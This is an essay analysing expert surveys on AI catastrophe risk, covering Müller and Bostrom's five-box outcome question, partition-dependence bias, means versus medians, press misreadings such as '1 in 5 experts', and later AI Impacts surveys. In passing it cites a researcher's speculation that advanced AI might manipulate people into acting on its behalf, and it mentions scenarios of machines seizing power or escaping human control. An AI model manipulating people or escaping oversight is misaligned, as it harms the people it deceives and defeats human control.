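An equal share is a sensible answer for someone who knows nothing about next week's weather. But the wording had the same effect when participants had some information. In another experiment, participants were told that a company would offer jobs to 10 of 100 applicants. They then read part of a letter recommending one applicant, K.T., as cheerful, bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. The median estimate of her chance of an offer was 40% when the wording suggested two possibilities, and 23% when it invited a comparison with the other applicants.

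Ding and Feldman repeated these experiments with 603 Americans. They found weaker effects for the weather, the job applicant and a women's lacrosse league, and no consistent effect for a question about share prices or a choice between $10 and a risky bet. The bias seems real, but smaller than the original experiments suggested.

Fox and Clemen (2005) propose in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* that people start from equal probabilities and then adjust them too little. In their five studies, people who knew more about a subject showed less of this bias, but even top experts in decision analysis were susceptible. AI researchers are probably susceptible too, especially on a question nobody knows much about.

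In the comments that PT-AI published, one of Müller and Bostrom's respondents, C. D. Spyropoulos, said he could not foresee whether the results would be "extremely good or bad", and found this frightening. Another, who was anonymous, had "no interest or opinion about the above questions". If such people answered the outcome question, spreading their probability evenly across the five options would have been a natural way to express ignorance. In the results, that answer would look like a considered one-in-five chance of catastrophe.

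*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a stated probability as a mixture of the support a person sees for an event and a prior belief. A simple version for a form with several boxes is

stated probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × (100% / number of boxes)

Here w is how strongly the form pulls answers towards equal shares. If w is 0, the form has no influence, and if w is 1, people ignore their beliefs and give every box the same share.

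Nobody has measured w for Müller and Bostrom's respondents, but the technical groups' answers put an upper limit on it. With five boxes, a person's answer for any outcome would be at least 20w percent. The mean for "extremely bad" was 6% in EETN and 8% in TOP100, so on this model the average w was at most 0.3 in EETN and 0.4 in TOP100. The highly cited authors in TOP100 also gave "on balance good" 40%, twice its equal share, so they clearly were not just splitting the total evenly.

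PT-AI's 18% for "extremely bad" is the group figure that the form could most easily have produced, because none of the group's five means was more than four points from 20. Most PT-AI participants did no technical work on AI, and *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which offers a general theory of how people judge probabilities, predicts a stronger pull towards equal shares where people know less. However, knowing how to build AI differs from knowing what it would do to humanity, and people with strong but conflicting opinions could also have produced such flat means. The AGI group's 24% is above the equal share, so a pull towards 20% would have lowered it.

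The table shows how much the question format could matter if w were 0.3 for everyone. The beliefs behind the published means were calculated first, and then used to calculate what the same people would have answered in two other formats.

| | All respondents | TOP100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean belief, without any pull | 17% | 3% |
| A yes-or-no question about catastrophe | 27% | 17% |
| The five boxes actually used | 18% | 8% |
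| Ten boxes, one of them for catastrophe | 15% | 5% |

Removing the pull toward 20% barely changes the overall figure, which was already close at 18%, but it lowers the TOP100 figure from 8% to 3%. The bias would therefore have made the theoretical and technical groups look more alike than they were. If the question had been yes-or-no, the most-cited authors could have given an average of 17% without being any more worried.

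A bias toward equal shares would distort the combined figure of 31% for a bad or extremely bad outcome more than the 18%, because the combined figure covers two of the five boxes and its equal share is 40%. With the same w of 0.3, the underlying belief would be 27%, which is closer to one in four than to the "one in three" in Müller and Bostrom's abstract.

Earlier answers can also influence later ones. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (2016) examines experts' answers to online and workbook questionnaires about continuous quantities. It finds that earlier answers act as anchors even in carefully designed questionnaires, and that the order of questions and whether they appear on the same page can change the amount of bias. Müller and Bostrom put all their questions on one page and asked for two probabilities of superintelligence just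 before the outcome question. Someone who had just chosen 10% might have been inclined to choose it again. Müller and Bostrom did not vary the order, so it is unclear whether this happened.

Partition dependence might also explain a result that surprised the blogger Scott Alexander in 2021. His Astral Codex Ten post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* discusses a survey that asked people working on AI safety and governance how likely AI was to go wrong in various ways. The five named scenarios, which included superintelligence, war and misuse by bad actors, received about equal probabilities, and only "something else" was higher. People's concerns may have become more diverse, as Alexander concluded, but respondents who didn't know which scenario was most likely could have given the same answers.

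### What a mean of 8% can hide

The TOP100 group's mean of 8% across 29 people represents a total of 232 percentage points. If two of them had answered 100%, they would account for 200 of those points, and the other 27 would average only about 1%. The EETN mean is even more sensitive to a single answer, since 6% across 26 people totals 156 points, and one answer of 100% would account for almost two-thirds of that. Changing one TOP100 answer from 0% to 100% would raise that group's mean by 3.4 points, but would raise the mean of all 170 responses by only 0.6.

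The published figure allows for two of the most-cited authors having been certain of catastrophe, though there is no sign that they were. The median TOP100 answer could have been anywhere from 0% to about 15%. It could not have been higher because at least half of the group must have answered at or above the median, and their answers can't add up to more than 232 points. For all 170 responses, the median could have been anywhere from 0% to about 35%.

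Müller and Bostrom note below the outcome table that its figures are means, unlike the medians in their other tables. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, but a few very late answers pulled the mean to 2081. A few high probabilities of catastrophe can raise a mean in the same way. The TOP100 group's mean was 8%, so an answer could be at most 8 points below it but up to 92 points above it.

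The best clue to the missing median for an extremely bad outcome is the set of answers about whether superintelligence would arrive within two years of HLMI. Those answers had a mean of 19%, close to the mean of 18% for an extremely bad outcome, but a median of 10% and a standard deviation of 24 points. If the answers about an extremely bad outcome were distributed similarly, their median would also have been about 10%. This is a guess, since people could have agreed more about one question than the other.

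The individual answers would settle the matter, and Müller and Bostrom said they had posted the raw data on the conference website. When they opened the form to the public in July 2014, *Questionnaire* (Müller and Bostrom 2014) directed people to PT-AI's *ai polls* page for both the experts' and the public's results. That page now has little more than a reference to the paper. Neither the page nor the paper gives a median or standard deviation for the outcome question.

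There is a good argument for using the mean. If one has no reason to trust any respondent more than another, the mean is the probability one would expect to get by adopting the opinion of a respondent picked at random. The median would be the same whether the most worried respondents answered 20% or 100%. But if two of 29 leading researchers were sure that HLMI would end in catastrophe and the other 27 were hardly worried, a reader would want to know both facts, and the mean alone can't show either. Müller and Bostrom should have published the median and the standard deviation alongside the mean, as they did for the dates.

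### Catastrophe without a cause or a date

The form did not mention any way HLMI might lead to catastrophe, so one respondent could have been thinking of a machine that seizes power and another of a war between countries that own such machines. An anonymous respondent suggested listing possible disruptive events and calculating the overall probability from answers about each. This would have shown what people were afraid of, but it could easily have made partition dependence worse. If a form listed ten bad outcomes and two good ones, a respondent who gave each an equal share would assign 83% to bad outcomes.

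The question was also about the impact "in the long run", with no deadline. The long run includes the years before 2100, so if respondents were consistent, their mean probability for a catastrophe this century caused by HLMI would have been at most the 18% they gave for the long run, and possibly much lower.

The probability is also conditional on HLMI existing. This probably made little difference for most respondents, because only 28 ticked "never" when asked when there would be a 90% chance of HLMI. Most of the others presumably thought HLMI was at least 90% likely to arrive eventually, provided that science continued without major disruption. The condition matters much more for people who doubted that HLMI was possible.

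Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, objects to such conditions for another reason. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his argument that they promote the idea that AI is an existential threat. He commented on Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire that the main danger might be HLMI manipulating people into acting on its behalf, though he doubted this would happen. When a later survey also told researchers to assume that HLMI would exist, he read the questions and declined to take part.

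This objection has less force against the 2012–2013 outcome question, which offered two good outcomes and two bad ones. But only the worst outcome had an explanation in brackets. "Extremely good" had no matching example, such as the end of disease and poverty, so respondents had a more definite picture of the bad extreme. It is hard to say whether this raised or lowered the 18%, since the mention of catastrophe might have brought frightening scenarios to mind or made people reserve that answer for the very worst ones.

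### How 18% became "1 in 5 experts"

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned about the survey's small samples and charted rescaled medians. Journalists mostly used the paper's means, and some mistook an average probability for a share of respondents.

In 2015, the computer security company Sophos published Naked Security's *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an ‘existential threat’*, which states that about 18% of experts believe this. But 18% was the mean probability that the 170 respondents gave for catastrophe. The share who thought catastrophe more likely than not could have been anything from none to about a third, because at most about 60 of them could have answered 51% without pushing the mean above 18%.

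The words "pose an existential threat" are also a problem, because a person can see a threat without expecting a catastrophe. Someone who gives human extinction a 5% chance might well agree that AI threatens human existence. If respondents understood the words that way, the share who saw a threat could have been far higher than one in five.

Naked Security also counted some of the probability twice. According to the article, just over half of respondents expected good outcomes, just under a third expected "bad" ones and a fifth "extremely bad" ones. But the "bad" figure, 31%, already included the 18% for "extremely bad". The three figures add up to about 100%, although they omit the 17% that respondents gave to a neutral outcome. Further down, the article prints all five means correctly.

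It then tries to allow for the people who did not answer. It argues that even if all of them had chosen one of the good outcomes, one in twenty prominent AI researchers would still expect their own work to bring about "the end of days". One in twenty is close to 6%, which would have been the average answer among everyone invited if all the non-respondents had answered 0%. But the 6%, like the 18%, is an average of people's answers, not a share of researchers.

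The *Epoch Times* made the same mistake. In the Slashdot post *What AI Experts Think About the Existential Risk of AI*, DaveS7 (2015) quotes the newspaper's claim that "a full 18 percent" of 170 leading experts believed that superintelligence would unleash an existential catastrophe if it emerged. The newspaper also replaced HLMI with superintelligence, an understandable error given the heading in Müller and Bostrom's paper, and counted all 170 respondents as leading experts, although only 29 responses came from the most-cited authors.

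One Slashdot commenter concluded from the error that for every two or three members of the profession who considered their job a net positive, there was one who considered it an existential threat to all humanity. The survey contains no evidence for this.

The mean probabilities in the outcome table are easy to misread as shares of respondents because the table looks like a multiple-choice poll, with five answers whose percentages add up to roughly 100. Many polls do report shares of people. RAI's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, for instance, reports that only 3% of researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, while 11% were most worried about malicious use. That 3% is still consistent with a mean probability of 18%, because a researcher could consider malicious use the more pressing problem and still give catastrophe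 an 18% chance.

Alexander summarised the survey more accurately in 2021. Writing on Astral Codex Ten, he gave figures of about 20% for people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields and about 7% for those in ordinary technical research, and warned that the least speculative people may not have replied. These separate figures are much more informative than a single figure of 18%, although most of the AGI participants on the "speculative" side also did technical work. But he also wrote that 5% of the experts in a later survey predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome, when that 5% was also a probability, not a share of experts.

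When Müller reposted his paper with Bostrom online in August 2025, the abstract still gave the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome as "about one in three", without the most-cited authors' figure of 21%.

An accurate news report could have said that people from two sets of AI conferences, a Greek professional association and a list of highly cited authors gave, on average, an 18% probability that high-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad for humanity in the long run if it were ever built. For the highly cited authors alone, the average was 8%, from at most 29 answers. Both figures are averages of the probabilities people gave, so they don't show how many experts expected a catastrophe.

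## The same outcome question in later and larger surveys

Müller and Bostrom hoped that someone would repeat their questionnaire to see how opinions had changed. The closest repeat is a series of surveys that Katja Grace has led at AI Impacts since 2016. Her team used the same five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and invited people because they had published research, regardless of their views on the future of AI. In 2023, respondents gave "extremely bad" a mean probability of 9%, which is half of Müller and Bostrom's 18% but close to the 8% and 6% that TOP100 and EETN gave.

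### Authors instead of attendees

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey. The team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The 2022 survey used the same two conferences. In 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts added three more (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). Researchers publish there to advance their careers, and most of their papers are not about the fate of humanity. The sampling frame is therefore much more like TOP100 and EETN than like the AGI group.

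As in 2012–2013, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and divide 100% among the five outcomes for its long-run impact. The wording of the worst outcome changed from "existential catastrophe" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 2023 survey also added an example for the best outcome, "rapid growth in human flourishing".

AI Impacts used the same term as Müller and Bostrom, HLMI, but defined it more strictly. Müller and Bostrom's HLMI only had to carry out most professions as well as a typical human, while AI Impacts required that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

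*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys together. It also cites a separate 2019 survey, in which Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked NeurIPS and ICML authors a similar question. The table compares these surveys with Müller and Bostrom's technical groups.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median for "extremely bad" | Mean for "extremely bad" |
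|---|---|---|---|---|
| EETN, 2013 | 26 | 10% | – | 6% |
| TOP100, 2013 | 29 | 29% | – | 8% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 20% | 2% | – |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5% | 14% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 9% |

### Means beside means

The 2016 figure of 5% is a median, while Müller and Bostrom's 18% is a mean. The 2016 survey also sampled machine-learning authors, whereas AGI conference participants were the largest group in Müller and Bostrom's sample. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that AI researchers became far less worried in three years. The 2022 and 2023 means allow a fairer comparison.

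The 5-point gap between those two means is surprisingly large. The share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" at least 10% also fell, from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, although the median stayed at 5%. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, because 559 people answered the question in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error of the difference would be about 1 point. The four new venues are not an obvious explanation either, since Grace and colleagues found that researchers who published there had similar opinions to those who published in the original two. Researchers may have become less worried during the year in which ChatGPT appeared, or different people may have chosen to reply.

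The same team asked the same question twice, fourteen months apart, and got 14% and then 9%, so a difference of one or two points from a 2013 survey means very little. The technical groups' 6 to 8% looks roughly typical of the wider field, though perhaps a little low. The theoretical groups' 22% is well above both later means, so it does not look typical.

The stricter definition might explain why the later means are higher than the technical groups'. A machine that beats people at every task is closer to superintelligence than one that does most jobs adequately, and presumably more dangerous. The rough calculation for TOP100 gave an 8% chance of an extremely bad outcome after HLMI, and 16% if superintelligence followed within 30 years. The later definition describes a machine somewhere between HLMI and superintelligence, and both later means fall between 8% and 16%.

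Where respondents came from may matter too. TOP100 was strongly American and EETN was Greek, while about 30% of the 2016 respondents had been undergraduates in Asia. In 2023, according to AI Impacts, people with an Asian undergraduate education gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment than others. The age of TOP100's senior researchers is less of a problem for the comparison, because Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the 2023 answers about extremely bad outcomes.

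None of this can show how the most-cited authors surveyed in 2013 would have answered ten years later, or how the authors surveyed in 2023 would have answered a question about Müller and Bostrom's less capable machine.

In the 2023 survey, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave "extremely bad" at least 5%. Sandberg and Bostrom had reported the same mixture of hope and fear among 35 people in Oxford in 2011, but could not say whether it was common among AI researchers. The 2023 results show that it was common by then, at least among those who replied.

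### Asking about extinction directly

AI Impacts also asked respondents for the probability of a single outcome, without having them divide 100% among several. In 2023 it randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of this question. All three concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species.

| What causes the catastrophe | Respondents | Gave at least 10% | Median |
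|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future AI systems | 661 | 51% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could end in catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them give at least 10%. The share who did was 51% for loss of control and 47% for the broader question, a difference small enough for chance to explain.

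The deadline had a clearer effect, though not a large one. Müller and Bostrom set no deadline, but the later answers suggest that most researchers who saw a substantial risk placed it within a century.

Changing from five boxes to a single number made much more difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for the first version of the single-number question in 2023, while the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%. Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the two types of question as close, which is true of the medians but not of the means. If anything, one would expect the single number to be lower, because that question did not ask people to assume that the machines would exist and because "extremely bad" might include other disasters.

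Partition dependence would produce a gap in this direction. A single number suggests two possibilities, catastrophe or no catastrophe, and pulls answers towards 50%, while five boxes pull them towards 20%. In the simple model used earlier, with w as the strength of the pull and b as the average belief without it,

five boxes: (1 − w)b + 20w = 9

single number: (1 − w)b + 50w = 16.2

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 30w = 7.2, so w is 0.24 and b is about 5.5%. This value of w is close to the 0.3 assumed earlier for Müller and Bostrom's respondents, under which TOP100's 8% became 17% on a yes-or-no question.

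The model can't be right for everyone. With a w of 0.24, nobody would give a single number below 12%, but half of the respondents answered 5% or less. The form would have to influence some people strongly and most people hardly at all. Wording may also explain part of the gap. Someone who, like David Davenport, welcomed the replacement of humanity by machines could have given extinction a high probability and "extremely bad" a low one.

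### A second 18%

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. The team analysed 1,580 replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

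The mean answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 18.3%, and the median 10%. Across all three versions of the question, the mean of the 1,489 answers was 18.2%. About half of the respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Smartmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* rounds the mean to 18%.

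The 2024 figure of 18.3% does not confirm Müller and Bostrom's 18%, because respondents gave it as a single number, whereas Müller and Bostrom's respondents filled in five boxes. It is better compared with the 16.2% from 2023, and Müller and Bostrom's 18% with the 9% from the five boxes that year. Neither news report gives the 2024 results for the five boxes. If the two formats still differed by as much as in 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" would have been about 10 or 11%.

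The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% also makes the change look larger than it was. In 2023, 47% of respondents had already answered at least 10% to the same question, so a small increase in that share was enough to move the median to 10%. The mean rose by about two points. Concern probably increased modestly, though a lower response rate could have contributed to the higher figures.

Portfolio also mentions that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less and less at the six venues. A list of authors from those venues was a good guide to the field in 2016, but by 2024 it missed many of the people who build the most capable systems.

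Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a smaller, more recent poll, in which the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Of these, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 9.7% (ten people) expected an extremely negative impact. The 9.7% is a share of respondents, so its closeness to the 9% mean from 2023 is a coincidence.

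Answers to the extinction question can also depend heavily on the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports answers to a slightly altered version from attendees of a Harvard University event on the subject. Their mean answer beforehand was 50.5%, about three times that of the 2023 researchers. The paper attributes the difference largely to self-selection, along with the changed wording, the use of answer ranges instead of exact numbers, and more than two years of progress in AI. The AGI group's 24% was also three times TOP100's 8%. The Harvard audience were not AI researchers, so the comparison is loose, but it makes self-selection a more plausible explanation for the high figure from Oxford.

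### Checking who replied

By response rate alone, the later surveys are no better than the early ones. The arithmetic that gave TOP100 a possible range of 2% to 73% would give the 2023 survey a range of about 1% to 86%. A commenter called lilly, replying to Grace's forum post about the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), objected that researchers who are not concerned about AI may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently.

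AI Impacts took more precautions against this than the early surveyors did. It paid respondents about $50 each in 2023, which gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to reply. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of those who looked at the questions in 2023 left without answering any. These people could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. If the questions about extinction had disgusted many sceptics, more of them would presumably have stopped there.

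In 2016 the team also compared respondents with a random sample of 399 authors who had not replied, whom it looked up on academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar. The two groups differed little in citations, seniority, gender or country of origin. Müller and Bostrom's follow-up, by contrast, depended on replies from three people to an extra email.

In 2023, women responded at about 66% of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But only about one in ten authors were women, so this hardly affects the result. If women's mean for "extremely bad" were 5 points lower than men's, their low response rate would raise the overall figure by less than 0.2 points. People who had studied in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, and since they gave higher probabilities of extinction, their lower response rate would have lowered the overall extinction estimate.

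These comparisons are limited because two researchers of the same age, sex and nationality can still disagree about AI. AI Impacts therefore looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, so enthusiasts for the subject can't be the reason for the overall median. The survey could still have missed sceptics, some of whom may have thought about the subject a good deal and dismissed it. A small number of very worried people could also have raised the mean.

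In the later survey, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave probabilities similar to, or only somewhat higher than, those of other respondents. If thinking about AI's consequences made researchers much more worried, the difference should have been larger. The gap between Müller and Bostrom's theoretical and technical groups therefore probably had more to do with who attends such conferences than with how much the attendees had thought about the subject.

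### The objections of 2024

When the 2023 results appeared in January 2024, many news outlets ran headlines about a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Scientific American interviewed several researchers who distrusted the survey. One of them, Thomas Dietterich, objected that it made people assume HLMI will exist. That is true of the five-category question, but the direct questions about extinction did not contain this assumption and their mean was higher, so the assumption can't have produced the worrying answers.

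Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part. He complained that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that such vague ideas distract from more urgent problems. The version of the question about losing control of AI was slightly more specific and got much the same answers, but "inability to control" still doesn't explain how extinction would happen. AI Impacts concedes that, because the questions combine extinction with severe disempowerment, the answers don't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some written comments suggest that it may be a small part.

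Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she does not usually answer requests for more work from strangers. She suspected that the sample would favour junior people, who get less email. The evidence is mostly against her, since respondents and non-respondents had similar seniority in 2016 and seniority hardly affected the answers in 2023. She also criticised the team for leaving out AI ethics conferences such as FAccT and AIES. Including them would broaden the sample but also add people who had chosen to work on the social effects of AI. Müller and Bostrom's sample had a similar self-selection problem with attendees of PT-AI and AGI, though ethics researchers might well lower the figure.

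Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and often treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace replied that her colleagues hold varied opinions about the risk and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against it. In the later FAQ she adds that funding for such work is easy to find, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on payments to reduce bias while introducing bias to please a donor. This is a reasonable answer to the suggestion of deliberate distortion, but less of one to the suggestion that people who worry about extinction are more likely to ask about it.

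*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns of a bias in the less alarming direction, because expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential.

Dietterich's more basic complaint was that most respondents do not analyze the risk carefully before giving a number. Their answers about dates support this. In the 2024 survey, the forecast for a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task was 2042, but for the automation of every occupation it was 2098, although the two events are nearly the same. Extinction estimates can be even less stable. AI Impacts cites an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which some people read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, before giving their answer as "1 in X". Their probabilities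 of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

Grace doubts that this result would hold up widely, since people who have thought more about AI do not give lower numbers. She agrees that the forecasts are not very reliable, but argues that a survey can still test the frequent claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction.
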